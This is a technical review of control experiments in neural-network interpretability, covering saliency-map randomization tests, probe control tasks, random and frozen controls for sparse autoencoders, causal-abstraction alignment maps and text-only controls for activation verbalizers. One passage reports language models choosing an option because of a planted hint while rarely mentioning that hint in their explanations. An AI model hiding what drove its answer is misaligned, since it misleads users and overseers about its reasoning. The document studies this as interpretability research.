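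Saliency maps that barely change when weights are randomized can still change when weights are altered in other ways. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to a family of rules that includes the z⁺-rule. They argue that random weights preserve the map because they are varied enough to reconstruct the activations. To test this, they set most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, while random weights had left them nearly intact.

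### The task can decide the result

For some images, a trained and an untrained network should give similar saliency maps. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each digit appears alone on a black background. Both networks can respond only to the digit, so two matching maps may both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore treat the task as a confounder and design tasks on which a correct map must differ from an untrained network's map.

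In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the added shape. In another, they put two ImageNet photos next to each other, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on all of these tasks. Its maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its maps for a random network highlighted both photos.

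These results are compatible with the proofs, because Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with an entirely random one. The early layers therefore differed too, and guided backpropagation does respond to those. Training on these tasks probably taught the early and middle layers to suppress the irrelevant object. The evidence is fairly weak, since it consists of example maps for readers to compare by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Still, it shows that the same method can fail the weight test on one task and pass it on another.

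### Noise, skip connections and signs

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from conflicting results on two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on random-weight tests. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each method scored highest, the class score fell faster for guided backpropagation and LRP than for the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Most of the researchers helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their objections can be judged on their merits.

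Binder and colleagues first object that noise does very well on the test. A method that ignores the model and returns a new random image every time would pass, because its maps before and after randomization have nothing in common. SSIM depends on the covariance between the two maps, and Binder and colleagues prove that when this covariance cannot be negative, a map with zero covariance minimizes the expected SSIM. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which lowers their SSIM for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

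The second objection is that randomizing the top layers changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should not highlight the lake before or after the randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and a unit above combines them with random weights. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

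Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer, can preserve even the network's output when that layer is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one of the last convolutions in ResNet-34, another image classifier, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained closely correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also barely changed, which was correct because the output it explains was largely preserved.

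Zheng and colleagues dispute that some maps survive randomization because of strong activations. They produced guided backpropagation and z⁺ maps using only the strongest or only the weakest tenth of a layer's active units. For the upper layers, the two maps were practically the same. This is evidence against strong activations being the main cause for these methods, but it doesn't affect the point about skip connections.

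The third objection is that the result can depend on whether researchers keep the signs of the scores. Integrated gradients fails the cascading test if they compare absolute scores but passes if they compare signed ones. Negative scores mark evidence against the class, so discarding the signs can remove the part of the map that depends on the weights. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters, but conclude that the test can show only whether randomization has an effect and cannot rank the methods that pass.

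### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Averaging removes much of the noise that had favoured gradient methods, and those methods' SSIM scores got worse. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the smaller ResNet-18. These reductions are modest, so the noise removed by averaging explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

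Efficient MPRT stops comparing maps with each other. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise in entropy after full randomization:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If randomizing the model raises a map's entropy from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. A method that returns pure noise has the same entropy before and after, so it scores about 0 instead of passing. The score's weakness is that two completely different maps can have the same histogram, and therefore the same entropy. None of the ten attribution methods tested reached the entropy of random scores, even when the model was fully random. No method was best on every task.

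### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Weight randomization has become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a standard metric. Recent papers apply it in very different ways, and some of their conclusions depend on which measure they use.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives the clearest example of how the choice of similarity measure can change the test's result. It tests an image classifier with a built-in saliency map. After full randomization, the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the new and original maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963, which by itself would suggest a clear fail. The cosine is high because the map is smooth and has no negative values. For instance, the maps (10, 11, 9, 10) and (10, 9, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the highest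 patch in each is the lowest in the other.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and instead uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores. This only partly fixes the problem, because uncorrelated noise also lowers a rank correlation and absolute scores hide changes of sign.

*LAYER* (2025), which explains how a network detects a form of lower back pain from medical images, uses a more doubtful version of this test. It reports that the average size of the saliency scores fell significantly after randomization, and takes this as confirmation that the scores rely on learned weights. But a random network may have smaller gradients everywhere. Dividing every score in a map by ten would also lower the average, yet leave the pattern unchanged.

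Other papers report stronger evidence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the parts of an image that are enough to preserve a model's output. On 100 ImageNet images, the regions it selected for the trained and random models overlapped by 4.2% on average (shared area divided by combined area). *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, uses five random models instead of one. It also compares the trained and random models' maps with the input, which can reveal a map that mostly copies its input.

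Some saliency methods still clearly fail this test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and found that SplitLRP's saliency maps stayed nearly the same, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00.

### What a pass and a fail establish

If randomizing certain layers changes the network's output but not the saliency map, the map cannot explain what those layers contribute to the output. A guided backpropagation map, for instance, cannot show why a network chose "busby" over "panda". If the output hardly changes, as can happen with a skip connection, a stable map may be correct. A map that fails this test may still be useful for other purposes, such as showing which edges the early layers respond to. Adebayo and colleagues note that even a map from a random network can reflect the architecture.

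A failed random-weight test is most convincing when a proof explains the failure, as the rank-one theorem does for the z⁺-rule. Without a proof, the result applies only to the network, task and similarity measure that the researchers used.

Passing the test shows only that the map changed and, if the researchers have ruled out noise, that the change came from the weights. It doesn't show that the map identifies the right pixels. Sixt and colleagues give an example that uses LRP-0 for the last, fully connected layers of VGG-16 and a rule similar to z⁺ for the convolutional layers. The maps change when the weights do, but mainly because whole regions become brighter or darker. The fine detail inside each region still comes from the early layers.

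Researchers need a different kind of test to find out whether a map is correct. They can blur the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the output, although the blurred images are unlike the network's training images. They can also design a task with a known answer, like the espresso next to the baboon. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, even though only the gradient had passed the original weight test.

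## Random models and frozen parts as controls for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A saliency method has nothing to train, so everything in its maps comes from the image, the network or the method's own rule. But researchers train probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can therefore learn from the data even if the network under study has learned nothing. A good control has to measure how much of a result comes from the probe or SAE itself.

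### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this contribution by giving the probe a second task that no language model could have learned. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can only solve this task by memorizing which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

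| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but lets the probe learn almost any assignment of tags to words. In this report's terms, 990 of its 1,000 units are dispensable. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

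Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scores higher on the real task because word identity is easier to read there.

A weakness of this method is that a high control score doesn't come from the probe alone, because the control task requires word identity, which the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after two of its tests disagreed. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, so it looked like the least selective of the probes compared. Another test in the paper had indicated the opposite.

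The way researchers randomize the labels determines what the control can detect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences, so that nothing connects a label to its input. The control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5, while the real probes were almost perfect. But when the labels are pure noise, no probe of any size can beat guessing on new examples. This result can therefore rule out some errors in the experiment, such as test labels that leak into training, but it is little help in judging whether the probe is too powerful.

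A control is usually more informative if it keeps the shortcut that a probe might exploit and destroys the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect discrimination.

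### A p-value from random networks

Researchers can also randomize the network and keep the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study of 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people. A standard analysis found places in the scan that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper proposes a test that would expose similar findings in neural networks:

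1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomize the network's weights, apply the whole method again, and record the new score. For a probe, this includes training a new one.
3. Repeat the second step B times and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 99 random networks, the denominator is 100. If no random network reaches the trained network's score, p = 0.01. If four do, p = 0.05, and if 30 do, p = 0.31. The formula adds 1 because the trained network counts as one of the 100. If it were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest, so p can't be lower than 0.01. Without the extra 1, a researcher could report p = 0 after trying a few random networks.

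The number of random networks limits how small p can get. With 20 networks, the smallest possible p is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides that threshold by 12, a standard correction for multiple tests, needs at least 239 networks.

The paper applies the test to linear probes on BERT, an older language model, using 100 random versions of it for comparison. In the first experiment, the probes predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random models. This doesn't prove that BERT has no representation of sentiment, because a random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and words like "terrible" give away much of the answer. In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of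 speech, and only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random models.

A third experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from the activations for their names in a small language model, Pythia-160m. This time the null models kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings. If the trained model had been compared only with guessing, all of that information would have been attributed to the later layers.

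The choice of null model therefore determines what the control tests. Randomizing everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null. This null would be useless for a linear probe retrained after the rotation. As shown earlier, the probe can undo the rotation, so it would score the same on the rotated activations as on the original ones, whatever the network had learned.

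### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues ran a similar control on SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- the model at initialization, before any training;
- a model with new random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix keeps its trained mean and variance;
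- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the trained model with noise as its input, drawn anew each time a word occurs.

The last version is a control for the other random models. In those models, a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so an SAE can still find regular structure. The noise in the last version removes that structure too.

To score a latent, a language model writes a description of it from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict whether marked words in passages activate the latent. At the largest Pythia size, the trained and random models had similar AUROCs on this test in all the layers examined, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the small models, which agrees with earlier work by Anthropic that found such scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

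Descriptions of latents in a random network can be correct. If a latent responds only to the word "bank", a language model will describe it well and get a high score, even though the network was never trained. Sparse structure in the input can also survive random layers. Suppose an embedding is the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂), which keeps the strengths z₁ and z₂ but changes the directions. This no longer holds exactly with nonlinear layers, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random networks with a ReLU seemed to keep the sparse structure or even strengthen it. The paper leaves open how much this explains in full-sized transformers.

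Heap and colleagues did find one simple measure that separated the trained and random models, the entropy of each latent's activation across different words. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. But high entropy alone is not enough to show that latents represent abstract concepts, because the noise control had the highest entropy of all.

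The results cover one family of models and one text collection, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. They cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their evidence does show that a high average interpretability score is not enough to conclude, as is common, that an SAE has found what the model learned.

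### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active per input, so a perfect solution was possible. They counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

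In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times as common as others. Each of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every input, found 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each found 7–9%.

These low percentages somewhat overstate the failure, because the SAEs found almost only the most common features. Under the distribution the researchers drew the frequencies from, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations.

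The simpler setting, in which every feature was equally common, provides stronger evidence. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance there but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its inputs well with an almost entirely wrong dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on active latents. The features in both settings were independent, which is unrealistic, but TopK also did best on a second synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

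### Three frozen controls

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose parts they had frozen at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each latent responds to an activation, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. There were three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
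- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, but its thresholds and the decoder train normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and may move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains normally.

The table gives results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five latents most related to it. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for, say, Paris with those for Tokyo. The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

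| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The paper's summary reports that the controls match trained SAEs, but its figures come from two different controls. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. The frozen decoder is close to the trained SAE on probing with one latent, but far behind on explained variance and editing. The gap in explained variance also appears with JumpReLU SAEs, where the frozen decoder scores 0.58 and the trained SAE 0.85.

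Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests are also evidence against the word "match". Over three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. The other differences may still be real, since a test with three seeds can't reliably detect a small difference. A few of the 30 comparisons were easy to win because the control had failed to train, including one on Llama-3-8B that explained none of the variance.

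Each editing score averages two parts, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5, because it leaves every fact unchanged, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to no effect. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the soft-frozen one 0.509. These scores probably match because neither SAE can edit much in that layer, so the metric can't show whether they differ.

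### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful control and the least random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction is 0.8 times that starting direction plus a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Training can set the direction of the perpendicular part freely. If that part points exactly along a true feature, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

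Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a latent still can't represent a true feature, because the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This calculation doesn't rule out latents that point partly toward a feature, and these may be enough for a good score.

An ablation in the same paper suggests that the learned part does much of the work. All the SAEs in this comparison started from uniformly random directions. (The frozen decoder in the table above used random directions with the covariance of real activations, which already gave it some information about the model.)

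| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.720 |

Letting the directions turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance and three quarters of the gap in editing. Learned directions therefore matter, though they apparently don't need to move far. Korznikov and colleagues observed something similar in a normally trained SAE, which had almost reached its final explained variance after 5% of training, while most of its directions were still close to where they had started. The soft-frozen control is better understood as a test of how far the directions have to move than as a null model.

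Even when the decoder is fully frozen, the encoder can still learn. Sparse probing and the interpretability score depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so a good result with a frozen decoder may reflect real learning. Freezing the encoder is therefore a better control for these two metrics, and the SAE with a frozen encoder did worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). The average score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

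The frozen encoder still scores 0.638 on probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A score of 0.69 on this test is therefore very little evidence that a new SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train the three controls on the same data and report the gap on each metric. Training an SAE of this size takes about 12 hours on one GPU, so this is practical. Testing whether SAEs are more useful than an ordinary probe requires separate comparisons with logistic regression.

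### A map that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test which algorithm a network carries out, and not only which concepts it represents. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A proposed algorithm might first work out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, store the result in a variable, and then use it to pick the name. If the network works this way, researchers should be able to find the variable in its activations, and copying it from an ABBA sentence into an ABAB sentence should make the network answer with the other name. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

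A variable rarely occupies a few neurons of its own, so researchers train an invertible function, the alignment map, that converts the activation into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. Usually the map is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be any invertible function, practically every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that:

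- the inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order;
- the network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The assumptions show roughly why the result holds. Because no two inputs share an activation, the map can in effect identify the input and look up the value of the algorithm's variable. After a swap, the new coordinates usually form a combination that no real input produces, so the map can send it to any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map, rather than the network, then carries out the algorithm's computation. The last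 assumption is necessary because without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel and leave the network's own answer.

An existence proof doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. On the sentences with two names, a nonlinear map reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, so the problem also occurs outside the cases it proves. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, the most complex map reached over 80% with random weights.

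Rotations gave much better evidence. Their IIA on the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own accuracy as it learned the task, but was sometimes higher, so even a rotation may learn part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. A rotation will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and a more powerful map may find the variable whether or not the network stores it.

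A harder test removes part of the problem. When the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, its IIA was low. A map that works only for names it was trained on has probably memorized them. Random networks and unfamiliar inputs are both easy to add to a study of this kind, and they catch different errors.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

Many studies find a direction in a network's activations, remove it, and check whether the output changes more than when they remove a random direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a direction that passes this comparison but fails a stricter one.

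The experiment used multiple-choice questions that began with a hint naming a wrong option, such as a statement that an expert had concluded the answer was C. The hint made three language models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but the models rarely mentioned the hint when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether it still influenced how the models produced these explanations.

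He compared activations for prompts that differed only in the option the hint named, and estimated a direction for each change of option. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions predicted the differences between activations on new questions with an R² of about 0.95. Removing the direction changed the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation by only 0.28% as much as a different hint does, though this effect was clearly above zero.

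Eftekharizadeh compared the real direction with two controls and got different results. The first control was a random direction with the same covariance as the activations. The real direction had a significantly larger effect in all three repetitions, so a study with only this control would have reported a success. For the second control, he shuffled the option labels and estimated a direction with the same procedure. This direction reproduced 61–76% of the real direction's effect. He had decided in advance that the share must be reliably below 50%, so the real direction failed this test.

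The shuffled direction is harder to beat than a random one because it is built from the same data as the real direction. Both are made by adding and subtracting the measured differences between paired prompts. Shuffling the labels changes how these differences are combined, but the result still lies among the directions in which a changed hint moves the activations. A random direction mostly reflects how activations vary for other reasons, such as the topic of the question. Beating a random direction therefore shows that the real direction is special in some way, but it doesn't show that the identity of the option is what matters.

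The shuffled control is also imperfect, because Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels separately for each question, which produced many more combinations of options than the original data contained. The real and shuffled directions may differ in more than the labels. He also checked how much each intervention changed the activation, since removing a direction has little effect if the activation has only a small component along it. For the shuffled direction in Llama-3.2-3B, the typical change was 0.83 to 1.04 times that of the real one, so the comparison was fair in this respect.

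The same check weakened a more favourable result from a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, which passed both controls when the experiment replaced the component along the direction instead of removing it. The real direction had changed the activation about three times as much as the shuffled direction and twelve times as much as the random one, so the size of the intervention alone may explain the larger effect.

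### A method that beats its controls

Controls of this kind can also support a method. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites Heap and colleagues' results as a reason to test labels by intervention instead of by interpretability scores. Its method works on attribution graphs, which trace how the latents of a cross-layer transcoder influence each other and the output. A graph for one short prompt can contain thousands of latents, so the method automatically sorts them into groups with labels such as "Texas" or "Austin".

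To test the groups of labelled latents, they gave Gemma-2-2B prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. As a control, they replaced the labelled latents with random ones from outside the groups, keeping the same number in each layer, and the success rate fell to 0.7%. A second control used the latents with the most influence on the output, regardless of their labels, and reached 4.2%.

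Birardi and Paulo tuned the intervention strength for the random latents as well as the labelled ones. The labelled groups had an advantage because the researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair but only three random sets. Four more random sets would hardly have closed a gap of 72 points. On other kinds of facts, the method's success rate varied widely but stayed well above that of the random latents: 77.8% against 0% for book authors, 41.7% against 7.6% for company founders, and 18.9% against 1.1% for painters' first names.

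These controls randomize which latents belong to a group but keep the transcoder's learned directions in every condition, so they test the grouping and not the directions. A transcoder with a frozen random decoder might pass the same test, which is worth checking because soft-frozen SAEs scored well on editing.

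## Withholding the activations from methods that put them into words

Some recent interpretability methods use one language model, a verbalizer, to describe another model's activations in plain English. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of latents. But unlike a probe, a verbalizer may draw its correct answers from general knowledge it gained in training, or from the text that the other model was processing. Random networks can serve as a control here too. A more direct control is to give the verbalizer the text instead of the activations and compare the scores.

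### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles by fine-tuning copies of the target, which is the model they wanted to study. An oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder for each activation. At each placeholder, the program rescales the target's activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h and adds it:

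h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The roughly one million training examples were questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the tokens just before or after the activations.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text. A verbalizer (AV) turns the activation h into a text z, and a second language model, the reconstructor (AR), turns z back into a vector. Training minimizes the average of

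‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a text sampled from AV(h)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. Researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the R² of the reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and verbalizers that started as plain copies of the target wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start by training them on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. A KL penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this starting point. FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

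### The same questions without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied the text-only control to two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an unmodified language model, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT), the forerunner of activation oracles, trains the verbalizer to answer questions. The benchmark, which earlier papers had used to evaluate these methods, consists of questions about simple facts. For example, the target reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. In the control, the same language model received the text and the question but no activations.

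| Share of correct answers | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
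| Average, Ministral-8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The first six rows are for Llama. LIT did significantly better than the control on the two questions about athletes, but this may be partly because the scoring checks only the first 20 tokens for the answer. LIT is trained to give short answers, while an ordinary model tends to be wordy.

A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer extracts any information from the activations beyond what is in the input. LIT must still have used the activations to identify which country the question was about, because it was never given the text.

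A tie is less surprising given that a text-only copy of the target computes the same activations as it processes the text. A verbalizer should beat such a copy only if the target has information the copy lacks, or if the copy fails to report something it has computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all their quantitative tests, and they use these tests only to compare NLAs with each other.

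The control also works for more practical tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asks an agent to predict how a model's behaviour changes when its prompt changes, and tests whether access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE helps. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites evidence that activation-based tools add nothing to such predictions beyond what the model's written reasoning provides.

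### Text inversion

In text inversion, a verbalizer recovers the nearby text from the activations and answers from that text. Li and colleagues showed that this is enough for their benchmark. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at one layer, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model. This two-step method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT.

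Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion because about 600,000 of their million training examples ask for nearby tokens. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes about modular arithmetic and then stops to reconsider. If the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the words the model wrote.

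To rule this out, the researchers kept the text at the tested position identical and changed what came before it. In one version, the earlier text said that a swimming pool was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide. In the other, it gave only the floor area, 250 square metres, which was too little to solve the problem. The researchers inserted the same neutral phrase into the target's reasoning in both versions and asked the oracle whether the target was missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

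### The verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer can also answer from memory. Li and colleagues tested for this with PersonaQA, a set of biographies of invented people. They fine-tuned the target on the biographies, gave it a person's name, and asked a verbalizer that had never seen the biographies for details such as the person's home country. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only control. But the names gave clues to the answers. When they shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3% for the country and was at most 8% for any other detail. When the details were also made-up words, its accuracy was zero for every detail.

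They then reversed the roles, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored about zero, because the target had no knowledge of the facts for it to read. LIT averaged 27% over the six details, slightly more than the 24% it reached when both models had learned the facts, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Guessing accounts for a good part of both scores, because each detail had at most ten possible values.

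Jakkli and colleagues found a similar problem with topics that the Chinese government censors. They used an oracle fine-tuned from a Qwen3 model to test whether that same model was hiding information. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers when it had the activations and in seven of nine when it had none. The sample is tiny, but the oracle didn't need the activations. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship the oracle inherited from Qwen3.

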